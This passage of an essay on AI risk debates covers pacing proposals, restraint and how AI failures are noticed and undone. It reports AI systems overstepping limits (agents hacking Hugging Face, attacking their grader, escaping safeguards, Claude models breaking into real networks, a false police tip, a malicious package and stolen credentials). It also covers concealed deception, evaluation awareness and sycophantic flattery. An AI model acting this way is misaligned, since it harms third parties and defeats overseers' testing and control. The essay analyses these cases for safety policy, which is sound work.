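The older version of this argument relied on a very rapid jump in intelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, traces most of the argument to writing from 2005 to 2008. Barak's objection is strong against a version that assumes a sudden jump from harmless assistant to superintelligence. But the first-try argument doesn't need that assumption, because even if models improve gradually, one of them could be the first able to take over. How much researchers will have learned from earlier models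 matters more.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, accepts much of Yudkowsky's case. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often treats this as if researchers could learn nothing from experiments beforehand. They can build small examples of alignment failures, test ways of inspecting models, and learn a good deal by trial and error. He also sees no reason for a drastic leap from weak to powerful systems, since developers can keep training a model as its intelligence gradually increases.

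Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree particularly about deception. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI might learn to look more aligned than it is, which would hide its other faults from researchers. If deception appears about as early as a typical fault, about half of the faults will appear after it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance too. He argues that solving it would let them find the other faults, and that if they fail to solve it, people are already doomed and the faults it hides hardly matter.

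Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a harder case in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above a certain level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study deception only in systems below the first level, and would have to hope that the same methods worked on much better deceivers. If a method seemed to stop deception in a system near the first level, they couldn't tell whether it had made the system honest or just better at hiding its deception. Greenblatt considers this case pessimistic but plausible, and still thinks researchers will probably be able to study deceptive systems before it is too late.

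In another reply to Christiano, a participant in the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* accepts that progress will be gradual until AI can do research by itself, but expects a jump to superintelligence soon afterwards. Developers would then find it very hard to stop while AI was capable enough to help with alignment but not yet far more capable than they are.

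Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thinks the book neglects this intermediate period. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he is quite sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone. But he thinks that by the time anyone can build it, researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AI, seen it do noticeable harm, and gained AI systems that can help them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI will be either too weak to help much with alignment or too dangerous to trust. Claude Sonnet 5's success in correcting faults in Opus 4.8 suggests that an AI too weak to be dangerous can still help, at least with faults that people can already measure. It doesn't show whether a more dangerous AI could be trusted, since neither model could have taken over the world.

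In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the book claims that present research is insufficient, not irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill asked in response how anyone could be so sure of that, particularly if researchers have help from advanced AI and gain extra time by keeping misaligned systems under control. This is the weakest part of the book's case. The difference between Before and After gives good reason to expect some methods to fail, but it doesn't show that every method researchers might develop will.

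Barak complains that no evidence from before the threshold seems able to change the authors' minds. One person in the discussion said they would be more hopeful if current models scored almost zero on tests for faults such as deception and deleting users' code, or if people completely understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Another warned against using the test scores this way, because researchers who push a failure rate down can mistake that for progress on the underlying problem.

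### Would a failure be final?

The argument also assumes that a misaligned AI would win. Jakub Kraus, in Lawfare in December 2025, counts this among three questions the book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Christiano thinks a single failure is unlikely to lead to the sudden disaster Yudkowsky describes, because other powerful AI systems will already exist by then and will have changed the world. But he agrees that an AI takeover could look like an abrupt coup, with little chance for people to resist. Other AI systems would offer much less protection if they had the same fault.

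Even a first success might not end the danger, because companies would go on building more powerful systems. If each new generation had a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that ten in a row were safe would be only about 60%. If researchers learned enough from each success to halve the risk from the next generation, that chance would be about 90%. The "first try" would then be a series of tries, and people could learn from each success but not from a fatal failure.

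Many critics who reject the book's near-certainty still find the risk unacceptable. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, with his own estimate towards the lower end, and wants many technical and political measures instead of relying on a ban. Shlegeris thinks the public should demand that developers keep the chance of extinction extremely low. He also thinks companies are not on course to justify confidence in their systems' safety. Christiano warns that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures may not force them to solve it in time. Finishing much of the safety work early therefore makes sense even if the risk is far below the near-certainty Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A worldwide ban is harder to justify at those lower figures, because its dangers and its chances of working then matter more.

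### How it differs from the precautionary principle

Critics sometimes treat this view as an application of the precautionary principle, which became prominent in environmental policy. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions, such as the rule Wildavsky attacked, require anyone who wants to introduce a new technology to show that it is safe.

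The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Taken literally, a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A government that bans nuclear power as a precaution may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. In AI's case, launching superintelligence might kill everyone, but a ban could leave people without cures for their diseases, and enforcing it by attacking a data centre could start a war.

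The first-try argument applies only where people can't test a technology under the conditions that matter and would not survive a failure. It doesn't cover a new drug, which can do terrible harm, because a company can test the drug on a few volunteers first and doctors can stop prescribing it. Yudkowsky does not demand proof of safety. He has written that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the likely alternative is an AI that kills everyone.

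This only partly answers Sunstein's objection. Humanity can recover from a long delay but not from extinction, which is a good reason to treat the two risks differently. But for the people Bostrom counts, the harm from delay is also irreversible.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited principle, that people should avoid the worst possible outcome when they can't assign reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and they care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. AI may meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the chooser's age and health, as does Bostrom's best launch date.

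## The view that AI should be slowed until safety catches up

A ban on superintelligence would last until researchers had finished the safety work, however long that took. Some people who share the fear behind the ban would rather slow capabilities work and speed up safety work, so that the safety work finishes first. They point out that companies choose how many chips and researchers to put into making models more capable, and that governments can influence that choice.

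### Defences first

Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that people could suppress an important technology forever, but thought they could often influence which of two technologies arrived first. In the case of nanotechnology, which builds things on the scale of molecules, he wanted defensive systems working before many countries could make weapons with it.

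In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an approach he called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Like Andreessen, Buterin is enthusiastic about most technology, but he wants people to develop protective technology first. For example, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production would make an engineered pandemic less deadly.

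A company or a city can do this work without its rivals' agreement. It helps most against people who misuse AI, and much less against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses no defender had thought of. In January 2025, Buterin also suggested that manufacturers build controls into AI chips so that international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

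### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up. He also has reasons to want fast progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

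Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

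The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate to do harm nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for the date, which depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders prepare.

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
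2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

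A slowdown achieves little if researchers have no good use for the time. Amodei thinks this was a sound objection to the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the 2023 pause can reply that governments could have used the time to train inspectors and negotiate the agreements that Amodei now wants quickly.

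The value of a delay also depends on what the company does during it. Suppose a company does 6 units of safety research a year and 94 of capabilities research. If it delays its next model by a year but keeps the same split, it gains 6 units of safety research and has 94 units of capabilities research ready when the delay ends. If it splits its effort equally instead, it gains 50 units of safety research, more than eight years' worth at the old rate.

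*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei's essay by the evening of the day it appeared. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had come out against slowing down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomed the admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit that slows every company equally also protects the leader, which is a reason to let someone else set it.

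### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

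Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

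A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions because they could see how the company had planned to use its chips.

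Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay was announced, according to ABC News. This is only weak evidence against the fear that any pause would frighten investors away. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, the pause was short, and Nolan reports rumours that weekend of a major breakthrough at the company in using AI to defeat encryption.

### Why six weeks may buy three days

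The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of pause.

The estimate comes from the group's own computer model of AI progress, in which Anthropic starts the pretraining run six weeks late but continues its other research and development. This helps explain the small result, because engineers can spend the six weeks improving their methods on existing models. A run that starts in January can then use better methods than one that started in November, making up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Nobody can test such a model against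 an AI that speeds up its own development to this degree, so the figure is better evidence that the delay is short than that it is three days rather than ten.

The figure also leaves out most of Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay. If engineers use the six weeks to make the weights harder to steal, the benefit lasts as long as the model exists, even if the delay postpones the next dangerous capability by only three days.

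Anthropic's other measure may slow capabilities progress more. When a company finishes a better model, its researchers can immediately use it to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require them to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days first. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

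annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an outsider could check such a wait. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights, and may then use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. The developer could go on training the model in the meantime. If the rule forbade that too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in training methods would pile up unused.

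*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, makes a more drastic proposal. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the share for capabilities research would then be capped at 15%. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on such research. The chips freed by the cap would go to customers and safety work. The table compares Larsen and Dean's rough estimate with Lifland's figures for the other measures.

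| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
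| 15% cap from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

The waits achieve more than the training delay because they apply to each new model, but the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude stand between the start of rapid self-improvement and the decisive level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is shorter because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one waits. Gould and Bostock point out that even the 60-day version falls far short of the year or two that Amodei said researchers could put to good use.

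Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading that the wait would be 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. Lifland is less critical and calls the wait non-negligible, partly because it gives companies practice in slowing down.

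OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another kind of limit, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable, so developers would promise not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that developers could cheat. For instance, they could train an extremely capable model never to use the letter Z, so that it predicted ordinary text badly and stayed within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit also ignores improvements made after pretraining.

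### If rivals catch up

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei writes that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would therefore use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China, and possibly half or more of the lead over an American competitor.

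Another reader of the post about the training pause used numbers to make the case for carrying on. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and only 60% if anyone else does. Then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But every company can reason this way about itself. If they all do, they will race, even if they agree that going slowly together would give them a 90% chance.

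Amodei hopes to escape this through a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and others copy its precautions. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic then draws its competitors into both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. That is a bad trade-off if the industry's best safety practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes.

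Amodei relies largely on export controls on advanced chips to keep China from catching up during a slowdown. These controls might be enough for a slowdown of months. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need China's agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks development should resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

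Paul Christiano has also moved towards supporting a pause. In 2022 he thought researchers could learn a good deal from gradually improving systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted developers to pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

### Building the brakes

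Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more general argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He says that safe development depends on three abilities: making new systems safe, judging how dangerous they are, and holding capabilities back when necessary. Even if AI takes over most alignment research, the work will take some time. If people can't hold capabilities back, they will survive only if they happen to have that time.

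Carlsmith argues that if opponents of restraint accept that people would survive some realistic cases only by slowing AI a great deal, then by refusing to slow down they accept that in those cases "our plan is to die". He thinks opponents often avoid this point, though they can deny that AI might ever kill or disempower humanity. They can also answer that slowing down has its own dangers and could lead to more deaths in other cases. Carlsmith takes those dangers seriously, and is most confident about a proposal more modest than a slowdown, "building the brakes", under which governments and companies would make sure they could slow AI development if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

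People who disagree about the risk from AI can still agree to develop ways of slowing it down, because doing so doesn't require deciding when to use them. That work has to be done early. Staff at leading AI companies made a similar request in an open letter that OpenAI supported, saying that the world might one day need to pace AI progress. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the letter, Mowshowitz argued that without groundwork, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

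Restricting computing power is the obvious way to slow AI. AI research needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a very specific supply chain. Inspectors can count chips and find a large data centre much more easily than they can discover what a researcher has learned.

### Ten years instead of weeks

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a much longer slowdown, which the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the group's view: people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

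Under the plan, researchers are to use the decade to get alignment ahead of capabilities. The plan assumes that the deal may eventually break down and the race restart, so the slowdown has to produce results while it lasts. Companies must publish their research ideas, which lets outsiders check safety claims and makes it harder for either country to work in secret. Most progress in capabilities comes from additional computing power, which inspectors can see, while the governments hold back improvements in algorithms.

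The value of waiting ten years depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Starting from a 50% risk, ten more years would bring it down to about 17% if safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but only to about 45% if it removed a hundredth. About 620 million people would die in that time at today's rate, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is between nine and ten years at the faster rate of safety progress, which is almost exactly what Plan A recommends, and zero at the slower rate.

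New algorithms could also undermine the deal. Carlsmith explains that as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the deal's control becomes more dangerous. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a hidden group of chips with a thousandth of the necessary power today would have enough in ten years. Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms, but critics think it would have to go much further and restrict what researchers may tell one another, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons.

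One of the plan's authors is open to this if it becomes politically possible, but worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers. Secrecy would also create a new risk for the deal. If researchers found a very efficient algorithm that only the two governments knew about, each could run it in secret, and neither could easily tell whether the other had.

An alternative would limit the supply of chips, which would slow improvements in algorithms. One supporter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Plan S, a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop development for longer than Plan A. Supporters of both plans want a deal between governments, which would require two countries that distrust each other to accept inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*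 calls this kind of slowdown an extremely complex process of arms control. It quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree.

### What restraint could damage

A complete halt is the simplest deal to design. Carlsmith calls this "red-lighting" and contrasts it with "green-lighting", in which an international body lets developers take the next step once it judges that step safe. To judge that, the body would probably have to see how each country's systems work. American companies would not want to share their best algorithms with Chinese inspectors, and an American government might not let them. Negotiators could agree to a halt first and work out the approval process later, but they might need that process very soon if developers began to get around the halt.

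Carlsmith worries most that an agreement allowing development to continue in only one or two supervised projects would give whoever ran them enormous power. An effort to prevent an AI takeover might then enable a human one. Democracies could also restrain themselves unwisely and leave authoritarian governments ahead. If officials imposed limits clumsily or too early, the public might turn against safety measures in general. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith also worries that AI could leap ahead suddenly when a pause ends.

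These dangers vary with the method. A rule that every company must wait 60 days hardly concentrates power, but it also adds little time. A single international project could hold capabilities back for years, but it would pose the greatest danger of concentrated power. Despite these trade-offs, Carlsmith favours serious efforts at restraint and is somewhat more hopeful about regulation within one country than about international deals.

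### Promises and laws

A voluntary slowdown lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for dropping them is the same as the argument against stopping alone, which is that rivals would carry on and the more careful company would lose its influence. But the commitment mattered most when rivals would carry on, because a company hardly needs to promise a pause that wouldn't put it at a disadvantage.

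Days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and campaign group, published a statement saying that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organisers cited the February decision. The training delay came less than two weeks after the statement, so critics can see it as a response to pressure. Amodei says the company acted to hold itself to a higher standard. Either way, Anthropic slowed down when no promise obliged it to, which shows that it will make some sacrifice for safety. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause it once promised.

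Embedded evaluators could tell the public when a company broke its word, but they couldn't make it stop. Amodei therefore wants a law that would let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects bitter disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. That is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers caps on computing power, which an auditor can check without deciding whether a model is safe.

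The White House has been reluctant to impose a slowdown. In September, Parekh summed up the first official reaction to Amodei's proposal as "Washington and Beijing pass". The administration has also backed attempts to stop states from passing their own AI laws. But it has taken some of the steps Amodei wanted. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators.

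The government has shown that it can act quickly. Parekh writes that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Pacing AI development would require it to also limit what companies do with unreleased models, since companies use those to speed up AI research. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, so that a weak federal law would not block stronger state laws.

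## Which AI failures would be noticed and undone in time

Slowing AI down gives people more time for safety work, but how much time they need depends partly on which failures they could put right afterwards. A harm can be put right if

n + s + r < p,

where n is the time people take to notice the harm, s is the time they then take to stop its cause, r is the time they need to repair the damage, and p is the time from the start of the harm until it becomes permanent.

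Suppose a boat springs a leak that will sink it in 60 minutes. If the crew notice the water after 10 minutes, then take 15 to plug the hole and 20 to pump the boat dry, they finish with 15 minutes to spare. If they notice only after 50 minutes, the boat sinks before they can plug the hole.

The test is stricter than it needs to be when stopping the cause also stops the damage. A crew that notices a leak after 40 minutes and plugs the hole after 55 can pump the water out slowly, because no more is coming in. Other damage keeps growing after its cause is gone, so the repair is urgent too. A fire, for example, can keep spreading after someone picks up the cigarette that started it.

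### No fire alarm

Even after someone notices a harm, the people who could stop it have to believe it is serious. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) that no signal about human-level AI will ever settle the matter for everyone.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone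 else has heard it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs that general AI was getting close, but none that would make people agree it was. Whenever a program does something that seemed to need intelligence, critics can say the task was easier than people had thought, and they are often partly right. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

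A panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common-sense reading on which the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a program reached about 70%, which was still below the forecast threshold but much closer to it.

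MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that people who waited for agreement would, in the best case, act too late to help much and, in the average case, do nothing until it was essentially over.

Nine years later, his predictions look about half right. He wrote that, until the end, people would never be able to call human-level AI imminent without fear of looking foolish. But the heads of three rival companies have since backed Amodei's call to slow down, so that fear has faded. He was right that experts would still be arguing about the signs after the signs had become blatant.

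One reader of the essay objected that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If so, governments and companies could prepare for AI by choosing a warning sign in advance and practising their response. An anecdote in *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a forum post, fits this idea. The writer ignored a habit they knew to be unhealthy until a routine blood test showed a high level of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, and then changed almost immediately. The result was persuasive partly because doctors had already agreed what level counted as high, and few measures of AI have an agreed threshold like this.

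People can interpret the same AI incident differently. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a disaster will move people to act only if someone has already explained to them what it would mean. One contributor to the post argues that calling an incident a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation, since another person may see only a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

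People may also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the danger was always bad people, and ask permission to hurry ahead with an AI that defends against pandemics.

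### Faults that testers find first

Ideally, a company notices a fault before releasing a model, when there is nothing to recall. OpenAI did so in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

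That is a success for testing. But when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders had little way to tell whether the company had removed the tendency to deceive or only the signs of it, which is the difficulty Greenblatt described.

Tests are also less informative if models recognise them. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but it makes good behaviour in the evaluation weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it does not suspect one.

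The worst case would be a model that misbehaves whenever it does not suspect a test, and only then. If it failed to suspect one in 4% of runs, testers would have a 56% chance of catching it at least once in 20 independent runs, and a 98% chance in 100. Testing often enough could therefore expose such a model if the runs were independent, but they are unlikely to be. If a certain kind of scenario always looks artificial to the model, repeating it won't help, and a scenario in which the model could seize real power is probably the hardest kind to make convincing.

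### Months before anyone looked

Companies have been slower to notice what their models do on the open internet. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

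Anthropic found the model's false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

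The tip did no known damage because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, but Anthropic's monitoring did little to keep the impact small. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on a witness who did not exist, or questioned an innocent person, before Anthropic knew about it.

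More serious incidents went unnoticed for longer. In four cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. The tests were meant to run in a sealed simulation, and Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner company had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its sequel, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), give the dates of the break-ins.

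| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August or early September | About seven months |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | April 2026 or later | 24 July | Up to nearly four months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 72 days |

Anthropic was at first able to reach two of the three victim organisations it had identified in its July review, and they had not detected anything either.

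Anthropic worked quickly once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The evidence had been in its logs for months, so most of the delay came from nobody checking them, and continuous monitoring could greatly shorten it. But the first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed the January break-in. Anthropic found those transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had picked out, and found no further cases as serious.

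Anthropic was well placed to notice these cases because it ran the models and kept the logs. When a criminal runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no one else receives the logs.

### Switching a model off

A company can usually withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on its own computers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release.

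This is one of the best examples of correcting an error as it appears. Users noticed within days a fault that the tests had missed, and the company could undo it because it controlled every copy of the model. The fault was also easy to notice because some of the praise was absurd. Milder flattery might have lasted for months, and many users would have enjoyed it.

A model is harder to withdraw once people depend on it, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Most of them had only lost a favourite chatbot, and a hospital that had rebuilt its admissions around a model would have a stronger reason to resist.

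A company can also stop training a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten its controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

Some harms spread too quickly for this to help. In one incident in Anthropic's July review, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew it existed. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. The quick removal supports Wildavsky's case for resilience, since PyPI had built its defences without this attack in mind, but it still came too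 late to prevent the theft.

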